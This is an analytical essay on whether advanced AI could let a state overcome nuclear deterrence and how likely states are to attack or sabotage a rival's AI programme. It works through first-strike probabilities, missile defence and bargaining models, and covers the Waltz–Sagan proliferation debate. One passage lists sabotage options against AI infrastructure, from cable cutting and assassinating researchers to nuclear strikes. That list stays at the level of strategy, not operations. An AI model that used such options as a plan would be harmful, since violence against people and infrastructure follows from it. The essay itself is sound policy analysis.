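*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would justify the gamble. If π is the chance of complete success, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails and I the cost of making the attempt, the prize must be worth at least

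(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

The last column of the table uses this formula and ignores I.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Prize needed, compared with the damage from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than 1 in a billion | More than a billion times as large |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 6.5 times as large |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 22% as large |
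| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% | 2% as large |

The formula treats one surviving weapon as being as bad for the attacker as fifty, which exaggerates the attacker's problem. The result also depends on the assumption that each target's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the only possible failure was a single hidden fault, such as a decoy that fooled every sensor, with a 1 percent chance of ruining the whole attack. The average number of survivors would still be two, but the attacker would have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 200 targets and a 1 percent chance of destroying none.

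An attacker would normally look for such a fault by testing the system, but no state can rehearse a strike on its rival's real submarines. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. It could run better simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about the rival's forces that nobody could check. Lalwani asks whether a president, told by an AI system that it had found all of China's nuclear weapons, would be confident enough to attack.

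### Why more data may not be enough

In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist gives a more theoretical reason to doubt that a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He argues that no computer can be counted on to lift the fog of war. Lin (2025), reviewing the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains that the argument has two parts.

One problem is that the data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing, and the evidence for that theory may also be unreliable. AI could make this worse by producing convincing decoys, false radar signals and fake messages. Geist calls such a system a "fog-of-war machine" and thinks it could help a state hide its forces.

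Combining data from many sensors can also take an impossible amount of computing. Suppose three sensors each detect 20 objects, and a computer has to work out which detections belong to the same object. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them. The computer doesn't have to try them all, but no known method is guaranteed to find the best one quickly in every case. Adding sensors provides more information but also increases the number of possible matches.

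Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, admires the argument but points out two gaps. The mathematical results concern the worst case, and the cases a commander meets may be much easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough and take far less computing. This second gap matters most for mobile launchers, because an attacker with enough warheads can destroy a truck without knowing exactly where it is. Winter-Levy agrees that the problem is very hard but is not sure it is impossible.

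Geist's point about deception seems stronger than his point about computing, because some historical evidence supports it. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period is over, but according to the Modern War Institute, both armies in Ukraine have used large numbers of decoys to make each other waste ammunition.

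### Cutting leaders off from their weapons

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. American nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Using AI to find these bunkers would not help an attacker much, so hacking is the more plausible threat.

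The jump in hacking ability that AISI found in OpenAI's newest models makes this threat harder to dismiss. A state with a similar advantage might find flaws in a rival's command system that the rival had missed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that some of the weaknesses AI finds may have no credible fix. AI may also add new weaknesses to the systems it is meant to improve. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that states are already building AI into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards.

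AISI's networks were simulations on which models could make repeated attempts. Nuclear states keep much of their command equipment off outside networks, and Fearon expects them to separate it more strictly as AI improves. An attacker that wanted to test malware on the real system would risk discovery, and the defender could see the intrusion as the start of a war. The defender can also use AI to search its own code for flaws, although a country that trails in AI would search with a weaker model.

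Even a successful hack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister saying what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system designed to ensure retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. Hacking is therefore more dangerous as a way to gain time for a strike on the weapons than as a substitute for one.

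### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence has to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and destroy them within about half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Aschenbrenner thinks that AI could improve sensors and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 percent of some 300 weapons. If those weapons had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 percent that got through could have destroyed three cities. Defending the United States would also be harder, because it is much larger than Israel and intercontinental missiles fly faster than the weapons Iran used.

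Missile defence is most useful in combination with a first strike. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, every target holds one warhead, and the attacker's defences stop 90 percent of the warheads that survive. The defences raise the chance that nothing gets through from 13 percent to 82 percent. This is a serious problem for any argument that considers first strikes and missile defence separately. But if one submarine with 80 warheads survives, the same defences would let through eight on average.

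States can also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, partly out of concern about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. This might preserve deterrence, but it would be extremely dangerous. The bombs would deter the rival only if it suspected they were there, and it might go to war if it found one.

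A Ukrainian operation in 2025 supports both sides of the argument. Ukraine smuggled cheap drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy strategic bombers. This shows that it is hard to keep weapons out of a large country, and that a surprise attack can destroy part of a nuclear force. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Russia had said a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response, and Ukraine attacked anyway. But the drones did not hit Russia's submarines, so Russia could still retaliate.

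### Can wealth buy dominance?

Aschenbrenner expects AI and robots to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If two countries started with equal economies and one grew by 30 percent a year while the other grew by 5 percent, the first country's economy would be about 8.5 times the size of the second's after ten years.

That is a much smaller advantage than the United States and South Korea already have over North Korea. Winter-Levy puts their combined economies at about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country can outbid a rich one if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if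 its survival were at stake.

North Korea shows that a huge economic lead does not necessarily make conquest safe. It is an imperfect example of nuclear deterrence, because its artillery near Seoul helped deter an American attack in 1994, years before its first nuclear test.

A wealthier country could still win smaller disputes. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well in battle might seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital. Rapid growth could also pay for the sensors and interceptors that the other routes require. Even then, the rival would probably notice the construction and have some time to respond.

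### Would the defender have enough time?

The most important question in the dispute may be how much time the defender has to respond. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. A country that needs 11 years to replace a submarine could be vulnerable if AI made its existing ones detectable in two years. Decoys, nets and new patrol routes take much less time, but they may not be enough against a new way of detecting submarines.

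The Cold War shows that a country can be slow to fix a weakness in its nuclear forces. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The weakness lasted for years, though it never gave the United States a reliable way to destroy all of the submarines.

The attacker also needs time to turn an AI system's designs into working equipment, train people to use it and coordinate thousands of steps. If the plan depends on millions of new sensors or interceptors, the defender has a chance to see them. The most worrying case is therefore one that needs little new equipment, such as software that suddenly gets much better at finding launchers in data a state already collects. Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not know the software had improved.

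Progress in AI research makes a sudden improvement more plausible. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that AI can speed up research done largely on computers. This does not show that AI can detect a quiet submarine, which also depends on physics, sensors and data from real oceans.

China's lag in AI is shorter than the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's main scenario. But IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* rightly stresses that the gap in capability matters more than who reaches superintelligence first, and that gap could be large even if the lag is short.

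Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on AI producing working weapons faster than a rival can adapt, and on a government trusting those weapons in an attack it has never been able to test. Fearon's holds only if the rival notices the danger in time and a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. He also assumes that AI will not gain powers such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders, and admits he has no answer if it does. Fearon's assumptions are much easier to accept if AI improves over years. They are weakest if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani also say this case could change their conclusion.

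### A small advantage could still be dangerous

Suppose better AI raises an attacker's chance of destroying each of 200 targets from 90 to 99 percent. The attacker would still probably fail to destroy them all, but the average number of survivors would fall from 20 to two. Many academics think this makes little difference, because even a few nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe. American policy has long placed more value on limiting the damage, and a president who believed war was unavoidable might see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

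Fearon thinks a planned attack would still be unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Some Chinese military researchers already have a version of this fear. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found concern that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles.

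A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can disperse them, build more or let junior commanders who lose contact with the capital launch them. These steps make a disarming strike harder but raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never gives any country a way to win one.

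## How likely is an attack on a rival's AI programme?

A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent, or for its position as a great power, might try to damage the AI programme behind the threat. Burdette and Demelash of RAND wrote the fullest study of how likely this is, first as a working paper and then as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables they used. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

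1. The kind of shift in the balance of power that the state expects
2. How well the different ways of preventing it would work
3. How much they would cost
4. How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including harsh demands it might make once it is stronger

The bargaining model includes the first three but assumes the fourth, because its rising state always demands as much as its strength allows. Real governments don't expect this of every rival. Britain, for example, is not planning to bomb American data centres, although American AI companies are far ahead of British ones.

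Burdette and Demelash applied these variables to three scenarios for preventive military action. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A low probability makes sense because leaders would attack only if they expected a large shift in power, feared how the rival would use its new power, and thought force could prevent the shift without starting a general war.

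Applying the variables to the two motives suggests why preserving a monopoly is the more dangerous case.

| Variable | Attacking to stop a rival's monopoly | Attacking to preserve one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in power | The attacker has to guess what AGI will do | The attacker has AGI and can see what it does |
| Chance of success | The rival is close to AGI and may keep its methods and weights | The rival has further to go, and AGI may help with sabotage |
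| Cost | The rival may recover and retaliate with AGI | AGI may help the attacker limit retaliation |
| Expected conflict | Depends on how the attacker thinks the rival would use AGI | Depends on how far the attacker trusts the rival with AGI |

The nuclear record fits this finding fairly well. Israel has the only nuclear arsenal in the Middle East, and it bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, partly because Soviet forces could have overrun Western Europe. China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking it would be riskier than attacking any of the countries Israel bombed.

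### What leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Clark concludes from this that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, though he thinks most people would consider it crazy not to tell them.

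Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues also gives more weight to beliefs than to real capabilities, but it adds that a state with a motive to attack must still decide that force is worth the risk. Chinese leaders, for example, might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Halting an American laboratory would also cut off the models that Chinese developers learn from. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might even doubt whether the American government could control an AGI built by a private company.

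Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give another reason for doubt. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so policymakers have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But some of the language in Washington suggests otherwise. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

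The two governments' actions are probably better evidence of what they believe. The United States approved large sales of H200 chips to China, and China's government held up most of them. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a year or two would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it, or to turn down those means when its rival offered them. The American rule of November 2026 against remote access to chips is evidence to the contrary, but it is a much milder step than using force.

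CNAS looked at China's intentions in more detail, using four interpretations of its AI policy, and concluded that China's approach is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. If this is correct, the United States has less reason to attack now. But Beijing could still change its mind suddenly if AI starts to transform the American economy or armed forces.

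### Is a long wait more dangerous than a fast race?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage both worry that states will misjudge their rivals, but they disagree about whether faster progress would help. Kreps expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. She sees this long period of uncertainty as the main danger, and a faster race would shorten it. She compares the period to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also hopes that AGI itself could help leaders avoid mistakes, for instance by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade.

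Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks this pace makes a crisis likely. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up ways of talking to each other, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government might then feel compelled to strike with incomplete information. (Brundage calls this a "preemptive" war, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.) He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a clash before people can intervene.

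Faster progress could reduce the total risk of an attack by shortening the period before AGI. Suppose the risk is 1 percent each year. Over 20 years, the total risk is about 18 percent. Over three years, it would be lower than that unless the race raised the annual risk above about 6.5 percent. Kreps could therefore be right even if a race made each year several times more dangerous.

But Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast. She assumes that governments can see their rivals' test results and the scale of their computing, and she admits that a state that shares this information could lose out to one that keeps its progress secret. Competition already encourages secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. The bargaining model also supports Brundage on one point, since states find it much harder to reach a deal when power shifts suddenly than when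 it shifts slowly.

The calculation also stops when AGI arrives, and the danger may not. CNAS divides the competition into four phases:

1. The United States and China are both pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the verge of having it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

Kreps mostly discusses the first two phases, but the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely would come in the third. That phase could be short. If China stayed seven months behind, an American monopoly would last about seven months. In that time, American leaders would have to recognise that they had a monopoly, decide to attack and prepare for it. By comparison, American officials spent 17 months, from April 1963 to September 1964, considering an attack on China's nuclear programme before President Johnson decided against it. AI might speed up the planning, but a president would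 still have to decide whether to trust it. A short monopoly would also be less valuable to preserve, unless the country holding it expected to gain a decisive advantage within those months.

### What happens in exercises

There is little direct evidence of how officials would behave in such a crisis, so RAND has simulated one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. A simulated national security adviser led each discussion, and participants had to recommend a course of action to the president. They first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked the government for support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

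Participants had trouble judging whether either claim was credible. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Participants' views on the advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Many of their recommendations were more ordinary, such as investing more, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to government data.

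Participants also differed over which danger was worse. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who worried most about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between states to reach AGI as a series of games, and similarly finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse or proliferation could create the conditions for cooperation.

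The exercise supports the view that beliefs about AGI's advantages affect how much risk officials will accept, but it cannot show how often a real government would attack. Six discussions are a small sample, and the participants faced no real consequences. The scenario also presented China's AGI programme as a clear decision with a budget and a deadline. Real intelligence reports would probably be vaguer, which could make officials more cautious or more inclined to assume the worst.

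CNAS wants the American government to go further and run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and holding diplomatic talks with China about AI.

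Planning of this kind is weak evidence that an attack is coming. The United States never carried out its plans to bomb China's nuclear facilities. An exercise might also show officials that a strike would fail, as Robert Johnson's 1964 study did. But planning is still risky, because Chinese leaders might hear about it and conclude that they should hide their own programme or prepare to attack American data centres.

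### Sabotage is more likely than war

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also doubt that cyberattacks would eliminate a rival's AI programme. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A state might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

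A state needs much less conviction to launch a covert attack. Mueller notes that if a state would lose little by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even when the attack will probably fail. This makes hacking and small acts of sabotage more likely than air strikes, at least if the attacker expects to avoid blame.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS has put numbers on this. He considers a case in which the United States is heading for superintelligence and China might sabotage its progress. He lists six kinds of attack, in order of severity:

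- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying criminals to cut cables
- repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers
- missile strikes on data centres and power supplies
- small-scale nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States

He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods near the end of the list. The table gives his estimate for each of three steps, assuming the steps above it have happened.

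| Step | Delaney's estimate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose its power or its government if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by six months or more. His figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. This would not necessarily mean war, since the United States might harden its data centres and carry on, but the estimate is still far more alarming than Burdette and Demelash's judgement.

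The second estimate, 60 percent, seems too high. China would probably start with hacking, and Stuxnet suggests that it would be hard to cause a six-month delay by hacking alone. To be sure of six months, China might have to use missiles, and Delaney thinks a missile attack is much less likely. He also acknowledges that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, so the second and third steps are not really independent.

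The first estimate depends heavily on the argument about nuclear deterrence. Someone who agreed with James Fearon that AI will not overcome deterrence might put the chance of China expecting such a loss at 30 percent instead of 70. With the second estimate unchanged, the chance of damaging attacks would then drop from 42 to 18 percent.

Delaney's analysis could also apply to other pairs of countries. He suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Russia also has a large nuclear arsenal to discourage retaliation. Most studies of an AI race focus on the United States and China, and so may leave out a country that has little chance of winning the race but something to gain by stopping it.

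Data centres are easy targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The strikes show that a government will attack an American company's data centres in a third country once a war has begun. If American companies put a larger share of their AI chips abroad, a rival could do more damage to American AI without striking American soil. However, the strikes were not preventive attacks, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop the United States from developing more advanced AI. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a country at peace would start a war over AI.

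### Taiwan and the 1941 oil embargo

AI could also help cause a war that does not begin with an attack on a laboratory or data centre. The most likely place is Taiwan, which China claims and where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Mueller adds that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent or force it to give in, even if AI had not helped cause the war.

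Chip controls may have slightly reduced what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. China cannot legally buy TSMC's best chips, so it would be hurt less if the factories stopped working, while American companies would lose their main supplier.

Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would still be a poor way for China to catch up in AI, because American companies would keep the chips they already have. Suppose China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents, the United States has five times as many, and neither can buy more from Taiwan. At Huawei's estimated 2026 production rate, China would need nearly 28 years to match the American total. It would catch up much sooner if its own factories expanded quickly, as some analysts expect. China's motive to disrupt Taiwan's chip production could therefore grow as it becomes more self-sufficient.

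Denying chips to China can be compared with the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off its oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war but thought waiting would only worsen their position. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor, and soon afterwards seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

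The comparison between the chip controls and the oil embargo on Japan is weak in several ways. Chips last for years, whereas oil is used up as ships burn it. Japan could pump oil from the fields it captured, but China would probably not be able to run TSMC's factories for long without Dutch machines, imported materials and cooperative engineers. Smuggling, rented chips and approved sales have also made the chip controls far less complete than the oil embargo. The controls have been in place for four years without leading to war.

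Yet a total cutoff could create a similar feeling that time was running out. Global computing capacity is doubling about every nine months, so a country that could get no new chips would see its share halve in each of those periods, even though its existing chips still worked. Its leaders might then reason as Japan's did, particularly if their own chip industry was failing and they saw AI as essential to national survival.

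### What would change the estimate

A deliberate war to stop a rival's AI programme seems unlikely at present, mainly because the most likely targets have nuclear weapons and neither government acts as if a decisive shift in power is close. Covert sabotage is considerably more likely, though much of it might achieve little and never become public.

The estimate should rise most if AI is clearly improving itself rapidly and the follower can no longer keep up. There are early signs of faster progress, such as METR's finding at Anthropic, and the gap between American and Chinese models grew in the autumn of 2026. A longer gap would matter more if it also showed in weapons or economic growth, because leaders would find it harder to dismiss. A war over Taiwan would also raise the estimate sharply, because attacks on AI facilities would look much less extreme once the two countries were fighting.

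An attack would be less likely if AI took years to change economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind would have time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack. Regular contact between governments might also help. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, though having a channel does not mean that either side will believe the other.

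Governments and companies can also make attacks less attractive by spreading AI development over several well-protected data centres with spare capacity, as Burdette and Demelash recommend. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whichever country is ahead. However, a rival that saw the United States start to move its most important AI work into protected sites might decide to attack before the move was finished.

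## Would wider spread make war more or less likely?

Trying to stay ahead in AI, or to avoid being left behind, makes sense only while there is a gap between rivals. The spread of AI may close that gap, but it also gives more actors access to powerful tools. Scholars of nuclear weapons have argued over a similar problem for more than forty years.

### Waltz and Sagan

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case that more nuclear states could mean fewer wars. He reasoned that states start wars when they expect to gain something without unacceptable losses. A nuclear-armed opponent makes such losses possible, because it can destroy cities even if its army is losing. He thought a small arsenal would be enough to deter an attack, since the attacker would have to be sure of destroying all of it. In 1962, for example, American air commanders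 promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest.

Waltz did not expect new nuclear states to be reckless. Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, often cited as rulers nobody could trust with a bomb, both became cautious when foreign retaliation threatened their hold on power. Waltz preferred gradual spread to no spread, but he opposed rapid spread because states need time to learn to live with new weapons.

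Scott Sagan, who studies how organisations fail, replied in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book in which the two men debated. He objects that the armed forces that run nuclear arsenals follow routines, protect their budgets and tend to fix a weakness only after it has caused a failure. The US Navy's leaders, for example, were reluctant to develop submarine-launched missiles, which became the safest part of the American arsenal. The idea's supporters within the navy had to get the backing of a civilian committee.

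Sagan also thinks officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war, because their training leads them to focus on military victory and leave the aftermath to politicians. In 1953 General Nathan Twining of the US Air Force warned against leaving American survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". The next year President Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Sagan worries about countries where no civilian can overrule the generals. In 1965 Pakistan's military-led government attacked India to take Kashmir before an expected Indian build-up was complete.

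Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

### The nuclear record since 1981

Waltz has been right so far about the worst case, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the number of nuclear states has grown only from seven, by his count, to nine. The record is therefore evidence about the effects of slow spread, with almost no bearing on rapid spread.

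Nuclear states have fought each other with conventional weapons. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) counts three cases of serious, deadly hostilities: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. The 2025 conflict began after terrorists killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there with cruise missiles and other weapons. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft, and both sides used drones and missiles before a ceasefire on the fourth day. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died. Both governments tried to limit the fighting, though each sometimes surprised the other, and American diplomats played a large part in ending it.

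In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) credits Indian and Pakistani leaders with more restraint than outsiders usually do. He also thinks that protection from full-scale war may encourage smaller acts of violence. He notes that in each crisis from 2016 to 2025, India responded with more force than in the last. Waltz can cite the leaders' restraint as evidence for his view, while Sagan can cite India's increasingly forceful responses.

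Statistical studies have not settled whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more or less likely. An earlier analysis implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2013) found that a computational error had inflated this effect by a factor of several million. Using better methods, their *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) found no significant difference in the likelihood of war. This is weak evidence that the bomb has no effect, because there have been too few nuclear pairs and too few wars to detect a moderate effect. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, reanalysed their data and found that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in military disputes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly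 more likely to engage in indirect conflict.

The bomb may therefore have changed how rivals fight more than whether they fight. The period before a state has the bomb seems more dangerous than the period after. *Conventional Wisdom* (Sobek, Foster and Robison 2012) describes the path to proliferation as often violent.

### A three-month lead and a three-year lead

Waltz's argument does not apply directly to AI. Two nuclear states deter each other because each can destroy the other's cities, and having a frontier model does not give a state that power. If the spread of AI makes rivals less likely to go to war, it will probably be because no state is far enough ahead for the others to fear it.

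A follower that expects to catch up within three months has little reason to attack the leader, because the leader would have only that long to turn its AI into a military advantage and use it. A leader with a three-year lead could do far more, so the follower would have more reason to attack early.

The leader's own temptation is harder to judge. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states that bargain over a flow of benefits while a new weapon spreads. Suppose only the leader has it, and the follower has a probability λ of getting it in each period. As in the earlier bargaining model, p1 and p2 are the leader's chances of winning a war now and after the follower catches up, c is each side's cost of war per period, and d discounts the next period's benefits. The leader attacks if

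λ × d/(1 − d) × (p1 − p2 − 2c) > 1 − p1 + c.

The right-hand side is always positive, so the leader attacks only if the shift in power, p1 − p2, is larger than the two sides' combined costs, 2c. If the shift is that large, a higher λ makes an attack more attractive, so a leader that expects to lose its monopoly soon is more likely to attack than one that expects to keep it for years.

Suppose the leader has a 75 percent chance of winning now and 50 percent later, and each side loses a tenth of the benefits if they fight. Let each period be a month, with next year's benefits worth 90 percent of this year's. If the follower needs three months on average to catch up, the left-hand side is about 1.9 and the right-hand side 0.35, so the leader attacks. If the follower needs three years, the left-hand side is 0.16 and the leader does not attack. The break-even point is about 16 months. Slower catch-up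 favors peace because the follower can concede everything to avoid war while it is weak, and three years of concessions are worth much more to the leader than three months of them.

Bas and Coe see this haste in the Musket Wars of nineteenth-century New Zealand. Maori tribes that had bought muskets from European traders attacked tribes that had none, knowing the traders would soon reach them too. The United States had less reason to hurry in the late 1940s, because its intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953. The Soviets tested one in 1949. Bas and Coe acknowledge that the heavy toll of a war could also explain why the United States did not attack.

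However, the example assumes that a three-month lead gives the same military advantage as a three-year lead. That was roughly true of muskets, which a tribe could use soon after buying them, but most uses of AI take longer to turn into military strength. If a three-month lead raised the leader's chance of winning only from 50 to 60 percent, the shift would be smaller than what the two sides together would lose by fighting, and the leader would not attack. Hacking may be an exception, since a state can use better software almost at once.

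| | Three-month lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's reason to attack the leader | Weak, because it will soon catch up | Strong, if it fears what the leader will do |
| Leader's chance to build new weapons with AI | Small | Large |
| Leader's reason to attack the follower | Urgent, but only if so short a lead is worth a war | Weak at first, stronger as the follower gets close |

The most dangerous lead may therefore be a medium one, long enough to give the leader a military advantage but short enough that the leader can foresee losing it. China's measured lag of roughly four to nine months in 2026 seems too short for most weapons programmes, though faster AI progress could change that. A longer lead could also only postpone the danger, since the leader's reason to attack grows as the follower gets closer. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack, meant to preserve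 a monopoly, the less improbable kind.

War can also come before either side has the new technology, if both know what it will do and one is much more likely to get it. Bas and Coe apply this to the Six-Day War of 1967, drawing on disputed research that traces the war partly to Israel's nuclear programme. They expect such wars to be rare when nobody can predict a technology's effects, which is still largely true of AGI. That uncertainty would shrink once one country had shown what AGI could do.

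### More capable states, more suspects

Two capable states form one pair of possible enemies, five form ten, and nine form 36. Most pairs would have no quarrel, but some would be regional rivals with a long history of fighting. Bas and Coe warn that competition between great powers can cause wars elsewhere, because the weapons it produces spread unevenly. By this reasoning, an open-weight model that reaches both sides of a regional rivalry on the same day is less dangerous than one a great power gives privately to its ally. The open-weight model would still give an advantage to the side with more chips and better engineers.

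If more states had advanced AI, sabotage would also be harder to trace. A victim knows whom to blame if only one rival could have corrupted a training run, but if five states are equally likely suspects, retaliating against one of them carries an 80 percent chance of hitting the wrong country. Investigators can usually narrow the list, but an attacker using a model that anyone can download may leave fewer clues about where the attack came from.

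Waltz thought no state would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because it could not be sure of staying hidden and the punishment could be terrible. This argument is much weaker for sabotage of a data centre, where the punishment would probably be milder. Waltz also imagined that a victim that did not know who had attacked it might use the occasion to strike a state it already wanted to silence. A state trailing both the United States and China in AI might even hope that each would blame the other for the sabotage.

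### Small groups

James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects the larger danger from AGI to come from individuals and small groups rather than from war between great powers. He fears AGI will give such people access to biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological ones. States have reasons not to use these weapons, including fear of retaliation and the difficulty of protecting their own people from a disease, but a group that wants mass death may have neither concern. If everyone could make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, Fearon thinks it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

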